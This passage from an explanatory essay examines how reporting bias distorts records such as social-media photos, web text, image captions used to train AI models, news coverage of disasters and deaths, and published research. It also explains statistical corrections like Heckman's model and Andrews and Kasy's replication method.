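The relationship was weaker in Vermont. Sonter, Watson and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics and Value of Nature-Based Recreation*, found that photo-user-days accounted for 22% of the variation in visits between 34 state parks, with both on logarithmic scales (a correlation of about 0.47). They used this relationship to estimate that all of Vermont's conserved land received 29 million visits over eight years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 million to 135 million. Photographs like these can help identify the busiest parks, but they give poor estimates of visitor numbers.

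Sonter and colleagues also found that a photo-user-day by a Vermonter represented more visits than one by an out-of-state visitor, which means Vermonters were less likely to post a picture on any given visit. Someone who swims in the same lake every weekend may care about it more than a tourist who sees it once, but the tourist is more likely to photograph it. A model that ranked lakes by their pictures would therefore give too much weight to tourists' preferences.

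Even an accurate count of visits would be an uncertain guide to preferences, because people go where they can get to. Half of the pictures that Wilkins and colleagues studied came from within 11 metres of a road. It seems more likely that people take pictures where they can stop the car than that the best views are beside roads. In Vermont, conserved land with less forest had more photo-user-days, but when Sonter and colleagues looked at changes over time, they found that clearing forest was associated with fewer visits. A planner who inferred from the first pattern that visitors prefer open country, and cut down trees as a result, could have driven visitors away.

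Researchers still use posts to study both visits and tastes. Hästbacka, Leppämäki and colleagues (2026) used them to gauge how often tourists in the Canary Islands visit natural areas and how interested they are in nature. Language models have made it much quicker to analyse the text posted with pictures. In *Leveraging AI and social media for actionable insights for nature park management*, Depietri, Ghermandi and colleagues (2025) used software based on ChatGPT to label the topics and emotions in 9,835 texts about Ramat Hanadiv, a nature park in Israel. The software made it practical to study many more emotions and themes, but it could analyse only the texts that people had chosen to post. The park receives about 650,000 visitors a year, and the texts came from many years, so nearly all visits left no text in the collection.

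### Pictures taken for other people to see

Most of the texts about Ramat Hanadiv were positive, but the posts alone don't show whether visitors enjoyed themselves or posted only about the good days. The park's managers told Depietri and colleagues that the negative comments were particularly new and useful.

People who post a picture usually expect somebody to look at it, and that can affect what they choose. At Kruger, pictures of people posing were much more common on Instagram than on Flickr, where wildlife took up a larger share, so the park's attractions seem to differ by website. Some of the difference is because the two sites have different users, and some may be because friends on Instagram want to see the traveller while hobbyists on Flickr want to see wildlife. The Kruger figures don't separate these explanations.

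*Could social media change your travel plans?* (Barrilleaux, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an audience affects where people travel. It describes three University of Georgia studies that surveyed more than 2,000 people about travel posts. The studies found that posts influenced travel plans in every age group, most of all among millennials, who were more likely to say that people who post about their travels look cool and that this made them want to visit the same places and post about it themselves. The surveys measured intentions, so they don't show how many trips changed. The researchers call the likes and comments a person expects from a post "social return", and one of them, Sabrina Rahman, says people seek it without knowing it. A questionnaire is a poor way to detect such a motive, so the surveys may also understate the effect.

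If expected likes influence where people travel, dividing the number of pictures of a place by the number of visits does not remove that influence. Suppose a couple choose Slovenia over France because fewer of their friends have been there, and then photograph a lake. Their friends' expected reaction influenced both the visit and the picture. Dividing by visits would correct for how many people reached the lake, but not for why they went.

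Chinese scenic areas have also changed to suit the camera, adding signs and other installations for visitors to pose with. 吴 (2026), in *青年调查：景区“审美在线”会激发消费意愿*, reports a *China Youth Daily* survey of 1,334 young people about them. About 15% accepted such installations as long as the photographs looked good, and 66% said it depended on the design. Another 16% disliked them because they spoiled the scenery, and 2% rejected them outright and thought less of the site. When the survey asked what would improve scenic areas, 82% wanted them to present local history and customs. A young woman in Nanjing complained that signs saying "I miss you in [place name]" had appeared almost everywhere, from city parks to the countryside. A model that counted pictures could conclude that visitors love these signs.

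Researchers could measure the effect of an audience by comparing the pictures people post from a trip with the ones they keep on their phones, since the photographer, the places and the camera would be the same. If someone kept forty pictures of a quiet temple courtyard and posted one of themselves beside the sign, the forty would be the better guide to what they had enjoyed. The comparison still wouldn't show where people would have gone if they had expected nobody to see the pictures.

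## What people leave out of captions and sentences

Writers leave out most of what they expect readers to know already. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) looked at word counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would estimate that murder is about four times as common as breathing.

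Reporting bias like this can lead a machine to odd conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme mention that Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database born before then were famous.

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the usual explanation for why people leave things out. People in conversation normally cooperate, which includes following two rules. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the listener needs and no more, so a friend doesn't need to tell you that they breathed all morning. The maxim of relevance is to keep to what bears on the conversation. A scratch on the left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but people are much more likely to mention the pregnancy.

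Both maxims produce silence, but for different reasons:

| | The reader would expect it | The reader would not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| It matters to people | Usually unsaid: she breathed all day | Said: she was murdered |
| It does not matter to people | Unsaid: she has skin cells | Unsaid: she has a scratch on her arm |

The table simplifies a little. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people often mention things they value even when the news is unsurprising, so reports of a forest fire cover the homes destroyed but seldom the chipmunks. Still, a topic's absence from text is consistent with three of the four boxes. A model can reasonably infer from the large amount of text about murder that people care about it. But there is little text about either breathing or skin cells, so a model can't infer from the counts that people care very much about breathing and have no opinion about skin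 cells.

Even when people mention something, how much they write about it is a poor measure of how much they care about it. "Red hair" appeared 383,000 times in the web text and "brown hair" 595,000 times. Brown-haired people outnumber red-haired people by far more than that, so people mention red hair much more often relative to how common it is. This is probably because red hair helps to pick someone out in a crowd, and it would be rash to conclude that people prefer it.

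### When the expected thing fails to happen

One way to tell the two kinds of omission apart is to look at what people write when things go wrong. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. People are presumably not late fifteen times as often as they are on time, so the counts suggest that readers take punctuality for granted and writers think lateness is worth mentioning.

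Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal an expectation. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that such a crash often hurts the driver. Someone who complains that both legs hurt assumes that people have two. A program can search for these kinds of sentence and collect the expectations they reveal, but it will still find many more reports of planes crashing than of planes landing.

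The method works only if somebody breaks the norm and somebody else writes about it. A norm leaves few complaints if everyone follows it or if nobody cares about it, so a lack of complaints could mean either. Similarly, people may have stayed away from a vase because it was precious or merely because it was out of the way.

### Whether it is in the picture and whether anyone would say so

Omissions are easier to spot in captions than in ordinary text, because the picture shows what the writer could have mentioned. People tend to call a yellow scooter yellow, but not a yellow banana. They mention a bicycle in one scene and leave it out in another. An ordinary image classifier trained on such captions learns to copy the omissions, because "yellow" counts as a wrong answer for most bananas in the training data.

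Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built a classifier that estimates two things separately. For a given word and picture, let $v$ be the probability that the thing is present, $r_1$ the probability that a person mentions it if it is present, and $r_0$ the probability that a person mentions it if it is absent. The probability of a mention is then

$$h = r_1 v + r_0 (1 - v)$$

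When people almost never mention absent things, the second term is close to zero and $h$ is about $r_1 \times v$. This has the same form as the product of occurrence and recording probability for a photograph album. Suppose a bicycle leans against a wall in the background, with $v$ at 0.95 and $r_1$ at 0.1. Then $h$ is about 0.1, so the model can be almost certain that the bicycle is there and still correctly predict that people are unlikely to mention it.

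The researchers used about 80,000 pictures from COCO, a collection in which paid annotators wrote five captions for each picture. They took the 1,000 most common words in those captions and, for each picture, labeled a word 1 if any of the five captions contained it and 0 otherwise. A neural network computed $v$ and the two $r$ values from the picture and combined them into $h$, and training adjusted the whole network to bring $h$ closer to the label. For the first two of four passes through the data, the researchers fixed the $r$ values so that things were mentioned exactly when they were present. They then let these values change, so that the network could attribute a missing word to either absence or irrelevance.

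The measure was average precision, which is 100 when every picture that contains a thing ranks above every picture that doesn't. The score for finding 73 kinds of object rose from 63.7 with an ordinary classifier to 66.8 with one that modelled the omissions. A network trained on complete object labels scored 76.3, so modelling the omissions closed about a quarter of the gap. On Flickr photographs, where the task was to predict users' tags, the score nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2. An ordinary classifier with as many adjustable parameters as the new one did no better than before, so the larger network does not explain the improvement.

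The network also learned sensible estimates of what people mention. It rated people as likely to mention a hat on a cat or pink sheep, and unlikely to mention the colour of a pumpkin. These estimates are recording probabilities, calculated for each picture.

### What the object labels were for

COCO also has labels marking where objects of 80 common kinds appear, whether or not the captions mention them. Misra and colleagues kept these labels out of the training and compared them with the captions to count how often annotators had left out an object that was there. They found that annotators mentioned the most neglected kind of object only about half as often as it appeared, and that for many kinds most of the omitted objects were small or medium-sized.

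Without the labels, the researchers could have checked how well their model predicted captions, but not whether it was right about the pictures. As with the photograph album, captions alone can't separate the two factors, because a $v$ of 0.9 with an $r_1$ of 0.2 predicts as many mentions as a $v$ of 0.2 with an $r_1$ of 0.9.

The network nevertheless partly separated them, but only because of assumptions in its design. Its starting assumption was that people mention whatever is present. In the better-performing version, $v$ depended on whether the thing appeared in any of 144 regions of the picture, while $r$ depended on the picture as a whole. A bicycle looks much the same whether or not anyone cares about it, so the network could learn its appearance from captions with the word "bicycle" and then recognise it in pictures where the captions left it out.

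This only works for things that people mention at least sometimes. If no annotator ever wrote about electrical sockets, the network would have no examples to learn from and would treat sockets as absent from every room. Size is another difficulty, because a large bicycle is both easier to recognise and more likely to be mentioned. Ecologists had the same problem with distance from the coast in southeastern Australia.

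### What annotators mention when someone asks

The annotators were describing pictures for strangers, and what they left out depended on what they thought the strangers wanted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in collections used to train models that handle pictures and text. One was LAION-2B, an enormous set of web pictures with the short descriptions that websites attach to them. Only 0.3% of the descriptions contained "left of", "right of", "under" or "on top of", and many of those had nothing to do with the picture, such as "jeans under $25". After checking a sample of 100 by hand, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of all the descriptions used these phrases to say where something was. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

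Grice's maxims explain why people often leave the positions of things out of captions. Someone captioning a picture of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a cat left of a dog" takes more effort, suggests that the position matters, and leaves the reader wondering whose left is meant.

Models trained on LAION did badly at the things its captions leave out. Kamath and colleagues showed them pictures of two household objects and asked them to choose among four captions that differed only in the objects' positions. Guessing would give 25%, and the models scored between 26% and 31%. Larger models did no better. The researchers then compared 32 models that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power did not make them better at judging position or the order of events. It improved their counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of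 magnitude more computing power.

Adding descriptions translated from other languages did not help with position either. The score fell from 30.6% to 27.4%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language leave these things out. That is plausible, since Grice's reasoning doesn't depend on English, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it. The model with the translations scored slightly better on captions containing "not", but still below chance.

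Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers gave annotators the same 100 pictures with different instructions and counted the captions that contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Position | Number | What is absent or untrue | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From COCO, with no request for these | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| From PixMo, a newer collection, which asked for positions and counts | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
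| Written by Kamath and colleagues to ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The figure for time is low partly because the COCO instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened earlier or later. When annotators had to write at least 50 words, they gave positions and numbers about twice as often but still wrote nothing about absence or time.

Training on more examples that involve counting also improved a model's counting, though not by much. The researchers gave the model about 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share annotators had produced when given the researchers' instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to only 50.7%.

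The annotators who didn't mention absent things were able to write about them when asked. They had left them out because of the question they thought they were answering, and the same must be true of many other records. For example, a parent's caption of "Beach day!" on a photograph isn't evidence that the parent doesn't care whether the children can swim.

Some commercial models had largely overcome the problem with position by 2024. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on position, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 97% on "before" and "after". Captions with "not" were harder, and the best score was o1's 64.7%. These models are now several generations old. Their makers have not published the training data, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from scale, captions written to order, or something else.

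### The colour of bananas

Earlier research on colour found that models could inherit people's omissions. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) reported that "green banana" is more than four times as common in Google's collection of books as "yellow banana". They asked people to rate how often 521 familiar objects come in each of eleven colours, and compared the ratings with the predictions of language models trained only on text. The predictions correlated more strongly with the colours in the books (0.63) than with people's ratings (about 0.4).

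After extra training on 311 of the objects, a model that had learned from both pictures and text reached a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings for other objects, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. Text-only models also had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, nearly always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They were less reliable at giving a higher probability to a nanny tutoring a boy than to a boy tutoring a nanny. The researchers suggest reporting bias as one reason, since people write about unlikely events disproportionately often but hardly ever about impossible ones.

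### Whether a model can work out what goes without saying

A model that accounted for why people leave things out could, in principle, infer some of what is missing. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) tried this with news stories. If a football reporter writes that Denver won and that Kansas City was playing away, readers can work out that Kansas City lost and Denver was at home. The method assumes that writers leave out what readers can infer but include details that prevent a mistake, such as "Egyptian-born" in "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

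Their program learned rules from 56 incomplete records of American football games and used them to fill the gaps in 55 others. It completed every game that a program with the correct rules could have completed, while a version that treated the omissions as random completed half. The researchers found the same habit in 41 stories about hijacked ships. Of these, 25 gave either the country that owned the ship or the country whose flag it flew, but not both. The other 16 gave both, and they differed in 14. When a reporter names only one country, a reader can reasonably guess that the other is the same.

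*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill et al., 2022) proves more generally that if speakers never say anything redundant, a model that knows the exact probabilities of their sentences can work out which sentences follow from which others. This is possible because such speakers never say one thing and then add another that follows from it. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains that the proof assumes the text comes from many such speakers with different beliefs. Real speakers, however, often repeat themselves in case the listener has misunderstood.

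People also notice when somebody states the obvious. In an example from *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026), a speaker says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds, "She ate there!" Some listeners infer that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants, though people vary in how readily they draw such conclusions.

*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, infer how common an event is from the way a speaker mentions it. In one dialogue, a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" After remarks like this, people tended to lower their estimate of how often the person does the ordinary thing (here, being sincere). Without the "hey, guess what", they tended to raise it. Only 6 of the 28 combinations of model and method tested reliably made both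 the inference from emphasised ordinary events and the simpler inference that an unusual event, once mentioned, is more common than one had thought. Four of the 6 used larger models that reasoned before answering.

Many of the models failed partly because their judgments of what is ordinary differed from people's. GPT-5.4 with reasoning came closest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 for events meant to be typical and 0.51 for events meant to be unusual. No other combination exceeded 0.4 on both.

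Some of the dialogues imply a criticism, such as that Anahita is insincere because she seldom means her thanks. To catch it, a listener has to know that people ought to mean their thanks, not just that they usually do. People drew stronger inferences from these dialogues than from the others, and so did most of the larger models that drew the inference at all. This is some evidence that a model can use a norm left unstated in the conversation. It doesn't show where the model learned the norm, which its training data may state many times.

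Predicting the next word does not seem to be enough for this kind of inference. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used sentences in which a woman called Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Readers who have just learned that Mary is a surprising person tend to read "fork" more easily than "shovel". The same introduction raised the probability that language models gave "fork", but they still gave "shovel" a higher one, because the probability of an odd tool is spread across many possible tools. When reasoning models were asked to rate how well each word fitted, they favoured "fork". The models did less well with subtler cues. Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs both the probability of the information and the probability that a speaker would say it. Misra and colleagues separated much the same two quantities for pictures.

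A model that did all this well would learn what people take for granted, but people don't always value what they take for granted. Suppose everyone in an office usually stays until eight in the evening. Nobody mentions it, but several people comment when Lucy leaves at five. A model could correctly infer from their messages that staying late is the norm. But the staff may all hate the norm, and if none of them will say so in writing, their messages will look much the same as if they approved of it.

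## Which disasters and deaths the news covers

Governments count deaths whether or not a reporter writes about them, so news coverage can be compared with a better baseline than most records can. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) compares natural disasters abroad with the evening news on the main American television networks from 1968 to 2002. The disasters come from EM-DAT, an international database that includes those that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

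This gave them 5,212 disasters in 143 countries. They searched an archive of broadcasts for stories that named both the country and the type of disaster, from two days before it began to 40 days after, and found coverage of about one disaster in ten. They also noted which disasters received help from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which responded to 19%. These are the figures for seven of the types:

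| | Number of disasters | Share on the news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

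The death ratios show how many people would have to die in each type of disaster, per volcano death, for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano, if the country, date and number of people affected were the same. The last ratio, for food shortages, is very uncertain. In the statistical model, each tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. For equal deaths, the networks were 64 points less likely to cover a food shortage than a volcano, so making up the difference takes about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times as many deaths. A food shortage would have to kill 3.9 million people to match a volcano that killed 100, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 1.3 million. The networks covered only about one of the 38 food shortages. Some of the others may have reached the news after the 40 days, since famines develop slowly.

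Coverage also depended on where a disaster happened. An African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European disaster of the same type to have the same chance of coverage, and a Pacific disaster needed 91 times as many. More recent coverage favours similar types of disaster. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

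### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

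Eisensee and Strömberg wanted to know whether news coverage causes relief in general. Comparing disasters that did and didn't make the news would not be enough, because a disaster that is worse in ways the death toll doesn't reflect will attract both coverage and aid. They needed a factor that changes coverage but has no other connection with relief. The assumption that there is no other connection is called an exclusion restriction. Ecologists make a similar assumption when they suppose that distance from a road changes how many plants people record but not how many grow.

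The Olympic Games offer a good test of whether other news displaces disaster coverage. Organisers set the dates years ahead, so they are unrelated to when earthquakes happen, and the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Games while they are on. The researchers also measured how busy the news was by the time each broadcast gave to its top three items. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those items took up an average of 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

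A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three items took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. If the exclusion restriction holds, the effect of coverage follows by division:

$$\text{effect of coverage on relief} = \frac{\text{change in the chance of relief}}{\text{change in the chance of coverage}}$$

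For busy news the ratio is 3/4, so about three in four of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. For the Olympics it is 6/5, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise the figures are. After adjusting for deaths and numbers affected, the combined estimate is 68 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 points to more than 100. This estimate applies only to disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. A huge earthquake will receive relief anyway, and many small floods never will. Across all disasters, the researchers think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

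The Olympics could reduce relief for reasons other than news coverage, if officials neglected their work to watch or if the Games created political problems that distracted them. But when Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which were the most political, the fall in relief was just as large. Disasters that coincided with the Olympics or with busy news were no more or less deadly than others. The evidence that coverage affects relief is good, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

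### Heckman's correction

Eisensee and Strömberg had a list of all the disasters, including those the networks ignored. Often a researcher knows that some cases are missing from the record but can't observe what they want to measure in those cases. If newspapers are the only source for how much damage storms did, and reporters favour the worst storms, the average damage reported will be higher than the true average.

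The economist Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction that uses two equations. In the first, a case enters the record when $\gamma z + u$ is above zero, where $z$ stands for known factors that affect recording and $u$ for everything else that does. In the second, the thing of interest is $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ stands for known causes of damage, such as wind speed, and $\varepsilon$ for unknown ones. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the average among recorded cases is

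$$E[y \mid \text{recorded}] = \beta x + \rho\sigma\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(\gamma z)}{\Phi(\gamma z)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, $\Phi(\gamma z)$ is the recording probability, and $\phi(\gamma z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the same point. The correction term $\lambda$ is larger when recording is less likely. A storm that made the news despite a low chance of coverage was probably worse than its measurements suggest. The value of $\lambda$ is about 0.2 for a case with a 90% chance of being recorded, 1.75 for one with a 10% chance and 2.06 for one with a 5% chance.

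In an invented example, reporters cover 10% of storms normally and 5% during the Olympics. The covered storms cause an average of $47.5 million of damage normally and $50.6 million during the Games. The Olympics don't make storms more destructive, so the $3.1 million difference must come from selection. Dividing it by the change in $\lambda$, which is 0.31, gives a $\rho\sigma$ of $10 million. $\lambda$ is 1.75 at 10% coverage, so the average for all storms is 47.5 − (10 × 1.75), or $30 million. The researcher still needs a count of the storms that reporters ignored to calculate the coverage rates.

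Without something like the Olympics, the method depends heavily on the assumed bell curves. If wind speed is the only thing that affects both damage and coverage, then $\beta x$ and $\lambda$ both change with wind speed, and the method can separate them only because $\beta x$ follows a straight line and $\lambda$ a slightly curved one. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, tested this on 500 simulated cases. The standard error of the estimated slope was 0.16 when a separate factor affected recording and 0.45 when none did. The estimates became precise again when some cases were almost certain to be recorded, because selection hardly affects those cases.

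Toomet and Henningsen also tried a version with no separate factor in which the errors did not follow bell curves. The program usually failed to reach an answer. In one run where it succeeded, it estimated a quantity at −0.55, with a standard error of 0.06, when the true value was 0. Someone using real data would have had no obvious reason to doubt that estimate.

### Heart disease and homicide

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles that mentioned them in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. It included the 12 leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together, these causes accounted for 76% of all deaths.

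Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these 15 causes and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year, and its share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The terrorism figure is hard to interpret because an article about the anniversary of September 11, for example, can mention terrorism without reporting a death in America that year.

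The three outlets differ in their politics but covered the causes in similar proportions. A model trained on any of them would learn that murder gets far more attention than heart disease. This doesn't show that Americans care less about dying of heart disease than about being murdered, or that they would want a health service to divide its spending the same way.

### Victims in Israel and Gaza

Coverage can also differ in how it describes victims. AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, analysed more than 14,000 articles that the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English published in the year after Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. A language model picked out references to civilians and classified each as an individual's story or a statement about a group.

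The *New York Times* told one individual's story for every six references to Israelis as a group, and one for every twelve references to Palestinians as a group. Compared with references to Israelis, the odds that a reference to Palestinians told an individual's story were 41% lower in the *New York Times*, 29% lower at CNN and 15% lower at the BBC. Al Jazeera English showed no significant difference.

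AlShebli and colleagues also compared the number of stories about deaths and injuries with the number of casualties. By the end of the year, there had been about 20 Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one. The three Western outlets published roughly equal numbers of casualty stories about each side, while Al Jazeera English published roughly eight stories about Palestinian casualties for every one about Israeli casualties. These figures imply that, per casualty, the Western outlets published about 20 times as many stories about Israelis as about Palestinians, and Al Jazeera English about 2.5 times as many.

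The researchers call the Western pattern "equalization bias". By bias they mean a systematic departure from a baseline such as casualty figures, whether or not journalists intended it. They consider casualties a crude baseline and don't expect coverage to match it exactly. The October 7 attack would draw extra attention because it came first and killed more than 1,200 people in a short time, but they argue that this can't explain a gap as large as the one they found. They also report that Western journalists cast doubt on Palestinian casualty figures more often than on Israeli ones.

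Access may explain part of the difference in individual stories. Israel kept foreign reporters out of Gaza except for supervised visits with its military, and writing about someone's life is harder without meeting the family. Al Jazeera English showed no such difference, so access could be the whole explanation only if its contacts in Gaza were much better than other outlets'.

### Editors, audiences and novelty

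The gaps between what happens and what the news covers could reflect what editors value, what audiences want, or how new an event is. Our World in Data gives novelty as one explanation. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same each morning.

Novelty, in the sense of rarity, explains disaster coverage poorly. Food shortages were the rarest type of disaster in Eisensee and Strömberg's data and among the least covered, while the networks covered a third of more than 500 earthquakes. The networks were also about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, whereas boredom with repetition would make coverage less likely. Suddenness explains the coverage better, because an earthquake does most of its damage within minutes and a famine looks much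 the same from one day to the next. But sudden disasters may also be easier to film, and suddenness doesn't explain why an African flood needs many more deaths than a European one to get the same coverage.

Editors' values are harder to separate from audience demand, because editors try to guess what audiences want. Eisensee and Strömberg define "newsworthy" as how much the media think a story appeals to the audience, which combines the two. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) gives audience appeal as the main reason for biased news, along with the lower cost of producing sensational material. The three American outlets have similar coverage, which suggests that party politics has little to do with which deaths they cover. The similarity could come from professional habits their editors share or from their readers' shared interest in murder.

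Better evidence would come from a case where the audience changes but the editors stay the same. Snyder and Strömberg, in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, found a close example in American newspapers. When political districts match a newspaper's market poorly, fewer of its readers live in any one politician's district, and the press covers politics less. Redrawing the districts changes the match without changing who runs the newspaper. This suggests that audience demand is one cause of coverage, at least for politics.

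Researchers could compare the disaster and death stories that editors choose with those that readers open. If editors kept putting famines on the front page although few people read about them, that would be evidence of the editors' own values. Records of the stories editors turned down would also help, because a missing story may be one that no reporter offered. To test the effect of novelty on coverage, researchers could follow a single famine and see whether coverage rises when conditions suddenly change or when deaths peak.

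Even a clear finding that audiences want murder stories would show only what holds their attention. Someone who lost a parent to cancer may click on a story about a murder in another state and still care far more about cancer research.

### How coverage changes what governments do

Disaster relief also records priorities, but different ones from the news. The US government responded to droughts and volcanic disasters at similar rates (30% and 27%), while the networks covered 4% of the droughts and 30% of the volcanic disasters. A tenfold increase in the number of people affected raised the chance of relief by around 10 percentage points and the chance of coverage by only about 3. Officials seem to have given more weight than the networks did to survivors who needed help.

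But news coverage influences relief, so relief isn't an independent check on the news. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at another time. They could not determine how coverage influences relief. Viewers may press politicians to act, or officials may want good publicity or take a broadcast as a sign that the public cares.

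News coverage may also affect survey answers. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. Worried people may seek out crime news, but the news may also make people worry. If it does, a survey isn't a fully independent check on what a model learns from newspapers about fear of crime, because the newspapers helped shape the survey answers.

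## Which research results get published

Surveys are an imperfect check on crime news because the news may have shaped the answers. Scientific journals are easier to check, since a researcher can repeat a published experiment and report the result whatever it is.

Publication bias exists when a study's chance of reaching readers depends on its results. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, lists 14 steps between running a study and having its data included in a review of the evidence, including writing the paper, submitting it, satisfying a referee and being found in a literature search. People make decisions at every step, and the study's result can influence any of them. Scargle also retells an ancient example of the problem. Greek sailors who survived shipwrecks hung portraits of themselves in a temple on Samothrace. When someone cited these portraits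 as proof that the gods intervene in human affairs, Diagoras of Melos asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

The bias can be severe. Scargle imagines 1,000 studies of something that has no effect, with journals publishing only the 50 highest results. Someone who combined those 50 would calculate a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>48</sup> of getting such results by chance.

Scargle wrote the probability of publication as a function of a study's result, but considered the function unknowable because so many psychological and social factors affect it. Eighteen years later, Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, proved that one can recover the function from replications, up to a constant factor. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version of their paper, Andrews and Kasy (2019).

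### Swapping the original and the replication

In Andrews and Kasy's model, every study estimates a true effect, such as how much a training scheme raises wages. The estimate differs from the true effect by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Let $x$ be the estimate divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if $x$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The study is published with probability $p(x)$. This is a recording probability, like the chance that someone photographs a concert, except that it depends on what the study found.

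As with the photograph album, published results alone don't separate $p(x)$ from how often each result occurs. But suppose that someone repeats each published study with the same number of participants. The true effect is the same and the chance error is new. Before selection, nothing distinguishes the first result from the second, so a study that gives $a$ and then $b$ is exactly as common as one that gives $b$ and then $a$. In symbols, the density of such pairs (how common they are) is

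$$g(a,b) = \int \phi(a-\theta)\,\phi(b-\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\mu$ is the distribution of true effects $\theta$. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ leaves this unchanged.

Journals select on the first result only. Among published studies, the density of an original result $a$ with a replication result $b$ is therefore

$$f(a,b) = \frac{p(a)\,g(a,b)}{P}$$

where $P$ is the share of all studies that journals publish. Dividing the density at $(b,a)$ by the density at $(a,b)$ cancels both $P$ and $g$:

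$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)} = \frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

The true effects have dropped out of the formula. Nobody needs to know how large they are or how many studies remain unpublished.

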